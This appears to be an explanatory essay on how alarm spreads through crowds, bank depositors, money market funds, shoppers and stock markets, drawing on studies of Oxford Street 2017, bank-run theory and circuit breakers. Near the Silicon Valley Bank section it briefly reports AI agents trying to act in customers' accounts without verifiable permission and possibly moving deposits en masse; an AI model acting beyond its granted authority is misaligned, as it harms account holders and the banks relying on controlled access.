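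In one of the 26 incidents, a phone charger exploded on a train at Tower Hill station in London in September 2017. Philpot and Levine later analysed video of 40 passengers in the carriage. According to the University of Sussex report, about 23% ran as their first action, 19% walked, 16% picked up belongings, and 14% let others through. Almost everyone queued to leave. Most passengers used the exit furthest from the explosion, even when another was closer, so they may have been following one another.

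The timing of the false alarms only partly fits the theory. Ten of the 26 urgent incidents occurred in 2017, when several terrorist attacks struck Britain, and one of them was in a Manchester shopping centre the day after the Manchester Arena bombing. But Britain had five more attacks in 2014 than in 2017, and far fewer false alarms. The number of false alarms matched the number of people killed in attacks better than it matched the number of attacks. False alarms also rose after the Islamist attacks in Europe in 2015, but not after the far-right terrorist Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. Barr and colleagues suggest that people in Britain saw the 2015 attacks as aimed at people like themselves, and Breivik's as less relevant to them.

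This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers compared yearly totals on graphs, and ten years of data cannot separate the effect of relevance from that of other changes, such as the spread of attacks with knives and vehicles. Newspapers may also report false alarms more readily after a real attack, which would explain part of the pattern. In Northern Ireland, where police recorded 363 hoax bomb alerts in 2010, the search found only one false alarm in the decade. People there may have grown used to alerts, or journalists may have stopped finding them newsworthy.

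### Oxford Street, 24 November 2017

The largest of the British false alarms began at about 16:35 on Black Friday, the busiest shopping day of the year, when two men had an altercation on a crowded platform at Oxford Circus underground station. Some passengers thought they heard gunshots. Someone pressed the emergency button, and an announcement asked everyone to leave. Callers began reporting gunfire to the police at 16:38, and armed officers arrived within a minute. As passengers ran out of the station's eight exits, people in the street saw them and ran too. People fled as far away as Marble Arch, 0.8 miles from the station, before the police announced at 18:04 that they had stood down. Passengers, callers and police officers spread the alarm, and AI plays no part in the account.

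Barr and colleagues reconstructed the afternoon from 59 news articles, 34 videos, 57 social media posts and other records. They cross-checked these in a timeline of 184 entries and noted where the sources conflicted. In 2022 they also interviewed 39 people who had been there.

Only four of the 39 interviewees had heard what they took for gunshots. For 20 of them, the first sign of trouble was a running crowd. Thirty said they had seen or heard signs of fear in others, such as screams, terrified faces or a woman who left her shoe behind. One turned and ran after seeing a stranger's look of terror, without knowing what the stranger was running from. Another said she "would have been crazy to ignore it".

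Recent attacks shaped how people interpreted these signs. Nearly all the interviewees (36) knew of the attacks, and 26 mentioned them unprompted. Every attack they named was Islamist-inspired, although a far-right attacker had struck near a mosque in London's Finsbury Park that June. The researchers acknowledge that interviewees may have left that attack out because the others got more news coverage, rather than because it seemed irrelevant to them.

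Many people also hesitated and looked for more evidence. When a woman with blood on her face told one man to run, he asked her what was going on. In a University of Sussex timeline of the day, another witness describes passengers shuffling out of the station in good order. Then armed police pushed past, the witness heard what sounded like distant shots, and people started to run. Someone shouted that a van was mowing people down, and the scene became chaotic.

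The reaction to the police is especially useful for comparing the two accounts. Of the 25 interviewees who saw officers, some felt reassured, but many took the weapons, stab vests and urgency as confirmation of a terrorist attack. They ran or hid because of what they inferred from the officers' behaviour, as social appraisal predicts, rather than copying the officers, who were heading towards the supposed danger.

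That conclusion was reasonable, but the evidence for it was circular. The police were there because people in the crowd had called them, and when they arrived, they seemed to confirm what the callers had said, including about 600 reports of gunshots. A running crowd misleads in a similar way, because each runner looks like a separate witness even if everyone is reacting to the same noise. If an automated system detected people running and issued an alert, that alert would look like further independent confirmation.

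Social media added to the confusion. About half an hour after the first alarm, the singer Olly Murs tweeted from the Selfridges department store that he could hear gunshots. Some interviewees were checking Twitter, but others had no phone signal, so tweets cannot be the only reason people fled.

Twenty interviewees ran, 14 hid, others walked away, and one ignored the incident. People often slowed to a walk, then ran again at the next sudden sound. They pushed mainly at bottlenecks, such as shop doorways and the escalators at Bond Street station. Officers told people to shelter in shops, but staff in some shops told them to run because the police were clearing the area.

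Cooperation was patchy. People helped those who had fallen, and shop workers took in strangers although they feared that one of them might be an attacker. In shop basements and storerooms, people shared phones, food and information, and interviewees spoke of feeling part of a group only when describing places like these. This fits the social identity model, because people scattered across many streets, with different ideas of where the danger was, had little sense of a common fate.

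The interviewees were volunteers recalling events from more than four years earlier, and they had reason to present their behaviour as sensible. The researchers also screened out three people with signs of anxiety or depression, to avoid distressing them, so the sample may underrepresent the people worst affected. More seriously, people can report only the mental processes they notice. If fear had spread automatically, they might still have come up with reasons afterwards for why they ran. The interviews are therefore weaker evidence against contagion than the experiments on group boundaries, although videos and other records from the time support much of what people said they did.

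Barr and colleagues attribute much of the distress to uncertainty about what the threat was and where, and recommend that the authorities tell people more about its nature.

### Thresholds and cascades

A forecaster who knew how each person responds to others would still need to work out what the whole crowd will do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that the result can be surprising. He gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person acts too. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for that person. His main example was a riot, but the arithmetic applies equally well to people fleeing.

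Imagine 100 people in a square, each with a threshold for how many others they must see running before they run too. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 runs first, which sets off the person with threshold 1. Those two set off the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 flee. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still runs, but nobody follows because everyone else needs to see at least two runners.

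Granovetter's example ends there, but suppose we add an alert that makes everyone slightly more nervous and lowers every threshold by one, except the one already at 0. The two people with threshold 2 now have threshold 1, so they follow the first runner. That makes three runners, and the rest of the crowd follows.

| Crowd | Thresholds | Average threshold | Number who flee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 49.50 | 100 |
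| One person replaced | 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 49.51 | 1 |
| Same crowd after the alert | 0, 1, 1, 2 … 98 | 48.52 | 100 |

The first two crowds would look the same in a survey of average nervousness. Conversely, if a reassuring message raised every threshold in the original crowd by one, nobody would be willing to run first, and all 100 would stay.

In general, if *F*(*x*) is the share of the crowd whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r* is the share already running, then the share running at the next step is *F*(*r*). The flight stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. The result depends on the whole spread of thresholds. In another of Granovetter's examples, the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people act if the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, is just below 12.2, and nearly all 100 act if it is just above.

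Chance can have the same effect. Suppose each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common in a city and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of crowds (0.99^100) will contain nobody with threshold 0, so no one moves. Another 14% will contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1, so that person acts alone. About half of the crowds therefore do almost nothing, while others may flee in large numbers.

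Relationships also affect how much of the crowd seems to have acted. Granovetter considers someone who will join once half the crowd has acted. In a crowd of 100, 48 people have acted, including 15 of this person's 20 friends. If the person gives friends double weight, the share they perceive is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and they join. The same weighting could represent the extra influence of one's own group in the virtual-reality experiments.

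These examples assume that everyone follows their threshold exactly, but small errors can change the outcome. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulates people who sometimes act too early or fail to act when their threshold is met, with an average error rate of about 3%. The thresholds for each crowd of 100 were drawn from the bell curve at its critical point. Without errors, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With errors, every crowd reached nearly full participation within 25 steps, because someone acting early could raise the number of participants to the next person's threshold.

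Randomness in individuals thus made large crowds more predictable. Crowds of 1,000 reached full participation in about ten steps, while groups of ten remained hard to predict. The effect also depended on how ready people were to act. Macy and Evtushenko found that randomness made some crowds with too few natural first movers less predictable, because a chance action could start a cascade where otherwise there would reliably have been none.

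These results come from simulations, and neither paper tested its model on a real fleeing crowd. Unlike the simulated people in the simplest version, people on Oxford Street saw only their own part of the street, and many stopped running and then started again. Their thresholds probably also shifted as they heard rumours or saw armed police. The exact numbers should therefore not be applied to a real alert.

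The models give a deployer reason to distrust a forecast based on average fear, especially for small groups or when there is little time for chance to fill gaps in the spread of alarm. It is more useful to find out how many people would react to an alert before seeing anyone else react, and how many would follow the first few. The forecast should then give the probability of each outcome, because an average can describe something that rarely happens. For example, if half of all crowds stay put and the other half flee, a forecast that 50% of the people in a crowd will flee is wrong for every crowd.

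## Runs and hoarding, where joining the rush can pay

In 1951 the psychologist Alexander Mintz published an experiment in which groups of about 15 to 20 people pulled cones out of a glass bottle. Each person held a string tied to one cone, and only one cone at a time could pass through the neck. A group that took turns could empty the bottle quickly, but if everyone pulled at once, the cones jammed. No serious jams occurred when Mintz presented the task as a test of cooperation, but more than half of the groups jammed when each person could win a small cash prize for getting their cone out before rising water wet it, or be fined for failing. Accomplices who screamed to create excitement made little difference.

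Mintz applied the result to theatre fires. While everyone queues, each person does well by queuing. Once a few people push, those who keep their place risk being left behind, so pushing makes sense even for people who would prefer an orderly exit. The experiment is only an analogy, since nobody was in danger and Mintz changed the instructions along with the money. But it shows that incentives can cause a jam without any fear.

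### A sound bank with two possible outcomes

Banks face the same problem because they let depositors withdraw at any time but lend out most of the money for years. *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, which explains the standard theory in plain terms, treats this mismatch as part of the service that banks provide, so a bank cannot just keep all its deposits in cash. Diamond and Dybvig introduced the theory in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) and showed that a run can ruin a bank that would otherwise have paid everyone.

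Suppose a bank owes 1 to each of 100 depositors. Its loans will bring in 128 if it waits for the borrowers to repay, but only 80 if it sells them all early. Twenty depositors need their money now and the other 80 do not. (The figures are invented.)

If only those 20 withdraw, the bank sells a quarter of its loans to pay them. The remaining loans eventually bring in 96, or 1.20 for each of the 80 depositors who waited, so none of them would gain by taking out 1 today.

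If all 100 depositors rush to withdraw, the bank sells everything, pays the first 80 in the queue and has nothing left for the last 20. A depositor who joins the queue has an 80% chance of being paid, while one who stays home gets nothing. So joining is the better choice, even for someone who knows the loans were sound.

Economists call each of these outcomes an equilibrium because no depositor can do better by acting differently if no one else changes course. The table shows what happens in between.

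| Depositors who withdraw early | Each one who withdraws gets | Each one who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 46 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 80 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 or nothing (0.80 on average) | nobody waits |

A depositor who expects 46 withdrawals or fewer should wait, and one who expects 47 or more should run. This threshold is like those in Granovetter's model, except that it follows from the bank's accounts and applies to what people expect others to do, so a run can start before anyone has seen a queue.

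The run also destroys value, because it turns loans worth 128 into 80 in cash. An analyst can use the model to judge whether a bank is vulnerable to a run, but not to predict whether or when one will happen.

### Guarantees and freezes

A deposit guarantee changes the last column of the table. If the government promises every depositor at least 1, waiting can never pay less than withdrawing, so the 80 depositors who don't need cash have no reason to run. Olin Blog's *Reflections on the Diamond-Dybvig Model of Bank Runs* describes this as restoring a single outcome, in which people keep their confidence in the bank. In the example, the government would never have to pay if depositors believed the promise. A drawback of real guarantees is that insured depositors have little reason to care how their bank invests.

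A bank could instead promise to freeze deposits after 20 withdrawals. The other depositors would then know that three-quarters of the loans were safe, and again would have no reason to hurry. But the authorities may not keep such a promise. If everyone rushed to the bank anyway, only about four of the first 20 people paid would urgently need money. The freeze would lock out the other 16 people with urgent needs, who might have rent or wages to pay.

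Ennis and Keister (2009), in *Bank Runs and Institutions*, argue that a government that cares about depositors who urgently need cash will usually not freeze all the remaining deposits. It will allow more withdrawals, which strains the bank further. Depositors who foresee this have a stronger incentive to join the run. In an earlier version of the paper, Ennis and Keister note that governments sometimes ask depositors to prove an urgent need for cash. In the example, perfect screening would solve the problem, because paying the extra 16 would bring the total to only 36. If officials could not tell who was in need, they might have to let many others withdraw too, and after the 47th withdrawal those who had waited would get less than 1.

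The theory implies that a deployer must consider what it would actually do in a crisis, because people will respond to that as well as to the published rule.

### The run on money market funds in March 2020

American money market funds provide the clearest evidence that a protective rule can speed up a run. These funds pool investors' cash, lend it for short periods, and let investors withdraw it on demand. "Prime" funds lend mainly to companies and banks. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, investors withdrew more than $400 billion from prime funds in two weeks.

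In 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, adopted a rule to prevent a repeat. The rule took effect in 2016 and let a fund's board act if weekly liquid assets (cash and whatever the fund could turn into cash within a week) fell below 30% of the total. The board could stop redemptions for up to ten business days (a "gate"), charge departing investors a fee of up to 2%, or do both. No AI was involved, because the trigger was a fixed percentage and people made the final decision.

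Two of the five SEC commissioners voted against the rule. One of them, Kara Stein, warned that investors would rush to redeem before a gate closed. That same year, Cipriani, Martin and colleagues reached the same conclusion using a mathematical model. They also found that a fund in trouble might be right to impose a gate if it considered only its own investors, even though fear of gates could harm other funds. Shortly after the vote, they explained the danger for the public on Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

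Early in the pandemic, in the two weeks from 9 March 2020, institutional investors withdrew $96 billion from prime funds, about 30% of their holdings in those funds. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, examined whether the rule had made the withdrawals worse. They found that investors withdrew money faster as a fund's weekly liquid assets approached 30%. Funds with liquidity one standard deviation lower had extra outflows of about one percentage point a day, a third of the daily average during the crisis.

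Several checks by Li and colleagues suggest that investors were reacting to the possibility of gates rather than simply leaving the funds that were shortest of cash. Investors worried about cash itself should have looked at what a fund could raise within a day, but that measure did not predict withdrawals. In 2008, before the rule existed, outflows did not speed up as a fund's liquidity neared 30%. Because withdrawals can also lower liquidity, the researchers looked at changes in liquidity that came from loans maturing on dates fixed beforehand. These changes still affected withdrawals.

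Only one fund fell below 30%, and it imposed neither a gate nor a fee. Investors were therefore reacting to the prospect of a gate or fee. The rule also made the funds' cash reserves harder to use, because paying out liquid assets moved a fund closer to the threshold that investors were watching. The asset manager BlackRock told clients that the ratio had become an "amber flashing light".

This evidence supports the claim that the rule made the run worse, but not that it caused the run. Prime funds had suffered similar outflows in 2008 without any gates, and the pandemic gave investors another reason to withdraw in 2020. Li and colleagues could not study how investors behave once a gate closes, because none closed.

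The run eased after the Federal Reserve launched a lending scheme on 23 March. Banks could borrow from it to buy assets from the funds, which gave the funds cash without a fire sale. Over the next two weeks, daily flows at institutional prime funds improved by about 1.5 percentage points on average, and by more at funds with less liquidity. Offshore dollar funds, which held similar assets but could not use the scheme, recovered more slowly, so the scheme itself probably helped, beyond the general calming of markets.

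### Replacing the gate with a fee

Gensler (2023), then chair of the SEC, said that gates "may have encouraged runs in March 2020". That July the SEC (2023) abolished gates and stopped tying fees to the liquidity threshold. Funds must now hold more liquid assets. Institutional prime funds must also charge a fee on any day when net redemptions exceed 5% of the fund, unless the cost of raising the cash is trivial. The fee makes investors who leave on those days pay for the sales they force on the fund.

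CEPAR's *Consumer panic in the COVID-19 pandemic*, covered later in this section, discusses a similar question of timing in shops. The most detailed analysis for funds is Huang and Keister's *Can Redemption Fees Prevent Runs on Funds?* (2025), which models investors who can redeem today or later. It finds that a fee has the same weakness as a gate if the fund charges it only in a crisis. An investor who may need cash tomorrow, and expects a fee by then, does better to redeem today.

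In their model, medium-sized runs are the most dangerous. Unlike a bank, a money market fund can add up the day's requests before it pays anyone. A fund might hold 30% of its assets in cash and charge a fee only when the cash runs out. If 90% of investors ask to withdraw on the same day, the requests exceed the fund's cash and it charges them all, so nobody gains by being early. If 25% ask, they leave without paying a fee, and those who remain face a fund with little cash and a likely fee. If only a few investors run, the fund hardly has to sell anything.

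According to Huang and Keister, a fund that wants to prevent every run must sometimes charge the fee even on ordinary days, when many people happen to need their money. They also criticise the 2023 rule for basing the fee on the current cost of selling assets. That fee may be too low to keep investors from leaving if they expect markets to get worse, and it is higher than necessary when markets are stable. These results depend on a simplified model, and the new rule has not yet gone through a crisis like that of March 2020.

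Stock-market halts, such as the Chinese circuit breaker, raise the same problem of people acting before a known limit.

### Silicon Valley Bank, rumours and AI agents

A guarantee protects a bank only if it covers the depositors who might run. US deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and more than 90% of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, were uninsured. The bank had also lost money on its bonds as interest rates rose, so it was weaker than the bank in the example. In March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, according to the Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). Two days after the bank closed, the US authorities guaranteed all its deposits.

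Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, used Twitter data to study how far social media spread the bank run of early 2023. The third of banks with the most Twitter exposure before the run lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock-market value during it than other banks did. Neither losses on their assets nor their uninsured deposits explained the difference. Banks with more social media exposure also had larger outflows of uninsured deposits over the first quarter of 2023.

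The researchers measured exposure before the run, so the run cannot have created the ranking. But banks that people discuss online may also have customers who know one another and spread alarm by phone or email. The main result also concerns share prices rather than withdrawals, and shareholders may sell because they expect depositors to leave.

Evidence on AI-generated rumours is weaker still. In February 2025 two British firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper Communications, published a study in which they used generative AI to produce false headlines, websites and social media posts about banks being unsafe. Tech Monitor reports that they polled 500 UK residents, and 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money after seeing such material, while 27.2% said somewhat likely. Roughly 80% said they were likely to share it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests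 AI-generated 'fake news' could harm banks* (2025).

The poll measured only what people said they would do. Saying yes in a survey is easier than moving an account, which means finding another bank, and a real customer could check the story first. The firms' estimate that £10 of advertising could shift up to £1 million in deposits is a projection from these answers. The percentages also don't isolate the effect of AI, since a person could have written equally alarming posts, though more slowly and at greater cost.

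AI could also join a bank run on depositors' behalf if people let software agents manage their money. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that such agents might detect signs of strain at a bank and move deposits before anyone could respond. He also said that major banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags Market*, 2026). The experts in Crosman's *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (2026) thought that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia made such a run unlikely for now.

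These are forecasts, but the models help show what would have to change. Many depositors stay put because they are not watching the bank, which gives it time. An AI agent that checked on the bank every hour would remove that delay. A money market fund that adds up its withdrawal requests before paying might cope, because it would immediately spot a sudden rush of agents, but at a bank that pays each request as it arrives, the queue would just form faster. Agents built on the same AI model might also react to a signal together, which is closer to the problem with automated trading.

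### Stripping the shelves

Shoppers face a milder version of the depositor's choice. Someone who expects others to empty the shelves has a reason to buy early, even with enough food at home. *Preparing for a pandemic* (O'Connell, de Paula and Smith, 2021) measured this rush using records from about 17,000 British households that scanned the barcodes of everything they brought home. On 14 March 2020, nine days before the first lockdown, spending on staples such as pasta, rice and canned food was more than 80% higher than a year earlier.

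The records show that many more households than usual bought these goods, often only once, and that each purchase was only slightly larger. News reports had blamed a few greedy customers. In the 30 product categories where buying rose most, more frequent purchases accounted for 70% of the increase on average. Households in the highest social group bought 54% more of these products than a year before, compared with 33% more in the lowest group, so better-off households built up larger reserves.

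This pattern limits what rationing can achieve. O'Connell and colleagues calculated that a limit of two packs per purchase, in force for all four weeks before lockdown, would have cut the average rise in those 30 categories from 44% to 34%. Even that assumes nobody got round the limit by buying a second brand or coming back the next day. Supermarkets introduced limits only in the last few days, when demand was already falling, so we cannot tell from the records how well those limits worked.

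Politicians also asked people to shop responsibly. O'Connell and colleagues doubt that such appeals help much, again because the surge came from many households buying more often than usual rather than a few buying to excess. They inferred this from purchase data and did not test any appeal. Appeals might even do harm by suggesting that a shortage is coming. The Behavioural Insights Team, which designed a trial of appeals in Australia, was worried enough about this to include a group that saw no message. One of its messages warned greedy shoppers that "there will be gaps on shelves", which also gives other shoppers a reason to buy now. Another said that Australia produces three times as much food as it consumes.

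The timing of purchase limits may matter as well. The economist Timothy Neal, whom CEPAR quotes, advised supermarkets to move extra stock onto the shop floor before the government announced new restrictions, or to announce purchase limits at the same time as the restrictions. Shoppers who hear about the restrictions first, and expect limits to follow, have a few days to stock up.

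## Trading halts and the selling that precedes them

A trading halt during a market fall locks investors in, which gives them a reason to sell before it starts, just as investors in money market funds had a reason to leave before a gate. Economists broadly accept that this magnet effect is possible, but they disagree about how strong it is in real markets and whether the benefits of a halt make up for it.

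The United States introduced its market-wide circuit breaker in 1988, the year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by more than 20% on Black Monday. Other countries followed, and by 2016 more than 30 had trading halts or price limits of some kind, according to *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017). The table shows the current American and Korean rules, with falls and rises measured from the previous day's close.

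| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US circuit breaker, level 1 | S&P 500 share index falls 7% before 3:25 pm | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| US circuit breaker, level 2 | S&P 500 falls 13% before 3:25 pm | All share trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| US circuit breaker, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% | The market closes for the day |
| Korean circuit breaker | KOSPI falls 8% | Trading in KOSPI shares stops for 20 minutes |
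| KOSPI sidecar | KOSPI 200 futures rise or fall 5% for one minute | Program orders in that direction stop for five minutes |
| Kosdaq sidecar | Kosdaq 150 futures move 6% and the Kosdaq index moves 3% the same way | Program orders in that direction stop for five minutes |

A sidecar stops only program orders, so a private investor can still sell while it is in force. None of the halts discussed below involved AI.

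The main argument for halts is that they give people time to think. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, MIT finance professor Hui Chen says that after Black Monday, regulators wanted investors to "take a deep breath and gather some information" before trading again. In a fast fall, a potential buyer can't easily tell whether the sellers have bad news or just need cash. A pause gives the buyer time to find out, raise money and place an order.

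Halts may also prevent some forced sales. Many investors buy shares with borrowed money, and their lenders can make them sell if the shares lose too much value during the day. According to Chen, Petukhov and Wang, a circuit breaker makes very large price swings within a day less likely.

### When it pays to sell before a halt

Consider someone who holds shares while the market is falling towards a halt. Let *q* be the chance that the halt happens, and *p* the chance that this holder will need cash during it. Let *L* be the loss from being locked in at that moment, for example because the holder has to borrow at a high rate. Finally, let *c* be the cost of selling now, for example by accepting a poor price. With *L* and *c* as percentages of the holding, selling now pays if

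*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a holder faces a 30% chance of a trading halt, would lose 5% if it happened, and can sell now at a cost of 0.5%. The expected loss from waiting is 1.5% (0.3 × 5%), three times the cost of selling, so the holder should sell. With these costs, selling is the better choice whenever the chance of a halt is above 10% (0.5% ÷ 5%). The sale pushes the price down a little, which makes the halt more likely and gives other holders more reason to sell.

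How far this goes depends on who else holds shares. The next table divides holders into four groups that differ only in how likely they are to need cash. Bad news has put the chance of a halt at 21%, and each group that sells raises it by 15 percentage points. (The figures are invented.)

| Chance of needing cash | Sells once *q* passes | *q* when the group decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 21% | Sells |
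| 0.3 | 33% | 36% | Sells |
| 0.2 | 50% | 51% | Sells |
| 0.1 | Never | 66% | Holds |

If the news had put the chance of a halt at 19%, nobody would have sold and the chance would have stayed at 19%. With a figure two points higher, selling raises the chance to 66%. Similarly, in Granovetter's model of crowds, one person's threshold could decide whether everyone acted.

The formula also suggests what makes a halt more or less dangerous. A short halt lowers both *p* and *L*, because few people need cash in any given 15 minutes and those who do won't wait long. Closing the market for the day raises both. Setting the trigger further from normal prices lowers *q*. The rush can end because the cost of selling, *c*, tends to rise as more people sell, or because buyers step in when they think the price has fallen too far. The formula leaves out these buyers. It also assumes that holders can estimate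 *q*, but in practice they have to guess it from the speed of the fall.

### A magnet effect without a race

In the formula, sellers hurry because they expect a halt, which makes the halt more likely. Chen and colleagues show in their 2017 draft that prices can move toward the level that triggers a halt even if nobody is trying to sell before anyone else. In their model, two investors trade a stock that pays out at the end of the day. They know the same facts but disagree about how large the payout will be. The more optimistic one borrows from the other to buy extra shares.

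Without a circuit breaker, the price lies between the two investors' valuations. If *S*ₒ is what the share would cost in a market of optimists only, *S*ₚ is the same for pessimists, and *w*ₒ and *w*ₚ are their shares of total wealth, the market price *S* satisfies

1/*S* = *w*ₒ/*S*ₒ + *w*ₚ/*S*ₚ

For example, if the optimist values the share at 100 and has 90% of the wealth, and the pessimist values it at 98.50, the price is about 99.85.

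Now suppose the exchange will close for the rest of the day if the price falls 5%. An optimist who still owed money at that point could not sell if the news got worse, and might lose everything. The investors in the model will not accept any risk of that, so the optimist has to be free of debt when the market closes. The pessimist, who can no longer lend, must then put all of their wealth into shares too. The pessimist will do this only at their own valuation, so the price at closure falls to 98.50, however little of the wealth the pessimist owns.

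The optimist expects this and starts selling shares to cut debt before the trigger is reached. The price has to fall far enough to stop the optimist from selling even more. The closer the market gets to the trigger, the more the price reflects the pessimist's view.

Chen and colleagues worked through a case in which the optimist is right about the payout and starts with 90% of the wealth. The pessimist expects growth over the day to be two percentage points lower, and the expected payout has a daily volatility (the typical size of its swings) of 3%. A quarter of the way through the day, the circuit breaker lowers the price by up to 1.2% compared with a market without the rule. Volatility at the trigger is 6%, almost twice its level without the rule. Three-quarters of the way through the day, the price is at most 0.3% lower and volatility reaches 4.5%, compared with 3% without the rule. The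 effects shrink because a later halt locks investors in for less of the day.

In the model, a circuit breaker adds more volatility to a market with few pessimists than to one with many. If the pessimist in the example owned only 1% of the wealth, the normal price would be 99.98, but the price would still have to fall to 98.50 by the time the market closed.

In the model, the rule barely changes the chance of reaching the trigger when the price is far from it. The magnet effect grows as the price falls, then disappears at the very end, when the price would almost certainly reach the trigger anyway. For a halt that follows a price rise, the rule instead makes the market less likely to reach the limit.

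The draft was designed to show the drawbacks of halts, so it leaves out the problems they are meant to solve. Both investors already have all the facts, so they learn nothing during a pause. A halt also closes the market for the rest of the day, whereas the first-level halt in American markets lasts 15 minutes. The price and volatility figures therefore illustrate a mechanism and should not be applied to an actual exchange.

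In the draft, a circuit breaker reduces welfare because it stops investors from sharing risk. In the version published in the Journal of Finance (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), welfare can fall or rise, depending on why people trade. A halt blocks useful trades if people trade mainly to pass risk to those better able to bear it, but it can save them from some of their losses if they are mostly betting on mistaken beliefs. A deployer therefore needs to know why people are trading as well as how far prices are likely to move.

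According to the draft, price data from before a halt rule existed can make halts look much rarer than they will be, which can lead an exchange to set the trigger too close to normal prices. Suppose an exchange wants a halt about once in ten years, so it sets the trigger at a fall that happened once in the last decade. If there was no halt rule in that decade, nobody was selling because they expected a halt. Had the rule existed, such selling would have caused a halt on some days when the market fell close to the trigger and then recovered. A cautious exchange would count those days too.

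### Two markets that reopened and closed again

Before 2020, the American circuit breaker had stopped trading on only one day, 27 October 1997. It was then triggered when the Dow fell by a fixed number of points. At 2:36 pm the index was down 350 points, or 4.54%, and trading stopped for half an hour. When it resumed, prices fell quickly, and at 3:30 pm the index reached the second limit, a fall of 550 points, which closed the market early. Prices stabilised the next day. Regulators later switched to percentages, because a fixed number of points is a smaller percentage of a higher index, and required much larger falls to trigger a halt.

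China's January 2016 rule produced the same sequence twice in the four trading days it was in force. In both countries, the first halt came when the market was already very close to the level at which trading would stop for the day, as the table shows. The 1997 percentages are calculated from the point limits.

| Market and date | First halt | Closure for the day | Distance between them | Time from reopening to closure |
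|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 2.6 points | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2 points | 7 minutes |
| US, March 2020 | 7% | 20% | 13 points, with another pause at 13% | Did not close |

This pattern fits the formula. When trading resumed in China, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day. The chance of closure was therefore high, and being unable to sell for the rest of the day would be much worse than waiting 15 minutes. The first halt also gave traders time to work this out. In the United States in March 2020, prices had to fall much further after the first halt to reach the second trigger, and they never did.

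However, three cases are too few to establish the cause. Whatever made investors sell before the first halt could have kept them selling afterwards. Orders that people could not place during a halt may also arrive together when it ends, which can push prices down even if nobody expects another halt. To isolate the magnet effect, a researcher would have to compare the last two points before closure with a similar fall in a market that had no limit nearby.

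Hui Chen attributes the failure of China's trading halts mainly to a trigger that was too tight for a volatile market. He argues in Vereckey's article that emerging markets need wider limits than the United States because ordinary economic news moves their prices more. China's limits were narrower than the American ones. On this view, a halt can still be useful in a volatile market if the exchange sets a wide enough limit.

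### The evidence from March 2020

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the American circuit breaker stopped trading four times in ten days. Two groups of researchers who studied the period reached different conclusions.

For the 2024 article, Chen and colleagues used records of S&P 500 futures trades from 2013 to 2020. They calculated how far the market was from the nearest trigger at each moment, so they could learn from days when it approached a halt without reaching one. The results matched the model. As the market neared a trigger, volatility rose at an increasing rate, sharp downward moves became more likely than sharp upward ones, and people traded more than usual.

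The magnet effect is hard to isolate because a market close to its trigger has just fallen a long way, and large falls tend to bring volatility and heavy trading even where no halt is possible. The acceleration close to the trigger is stronger evidence, but large falls might also lead to more selling for other reasons, such as lenders forcing indebted investors to sell. The results support the magnet effect but don't show how much of the extra volatility it causes.

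The opposing evidence comes from a World Federation of Exchanges study of the four halts, summarised in its press release *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. The federation represents exchanges, many of which run circuit breakers, so it has an interest in showing that they work. The federation's researchers used detailed records of trades and price quotes for individual shares, and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. After trading resumed, returns on average stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative.

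The two sets of results may be partly compatible. Chen and colleagues studied futures over several years, whereas the federation studied shares around four halts. Trading can also be heavy without being aggressive, in the sense of demanding an immediate sale at any price. Many investors might place patient orders while a few cut their debts. Even so, a strong fear of being locked in should have been visible just before the halts, and the federation's finding is the most direct evidence that it was not. That finding rests on only four halts, all in one month and in a market with wide limits, so it is weak evidence about markets with narrow limits like China's.

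The improvement after the halts is weaker evidence, because a circuit breaker stops trading at an extreme moment, and calmer moments often follow extreme ones anyway. To show that the halts helped, researchers would need similar shares that kept trading, but a market-wide halt leaves none. The federation compared the smallest companies in the S&P 500 with companies just outside it and found no significant difference. However, the circuit breaker had stopped trading in both groups, so the comparison tests whether index membership matters and cannot show what would have happened without a halt.

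One of the federation's results counts against the argument that halts attract buyers. Liquidity suppliers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell, became more reluctant to trade after market-wide halts than after pauses in single shares. They may take a market-wide halt as a sign of greater danger, or such halts may happen on worse days.

The two groups also disagree about whether the halts were needed. Nandini Sukumar, the federation's chief executive, said they had helped relieve pressure in the market. Hui Chen told Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices approached the trigger, so the market would probably have functioned without them. Neither view can be proved, because nobody observed the same days without a circuit breaker.

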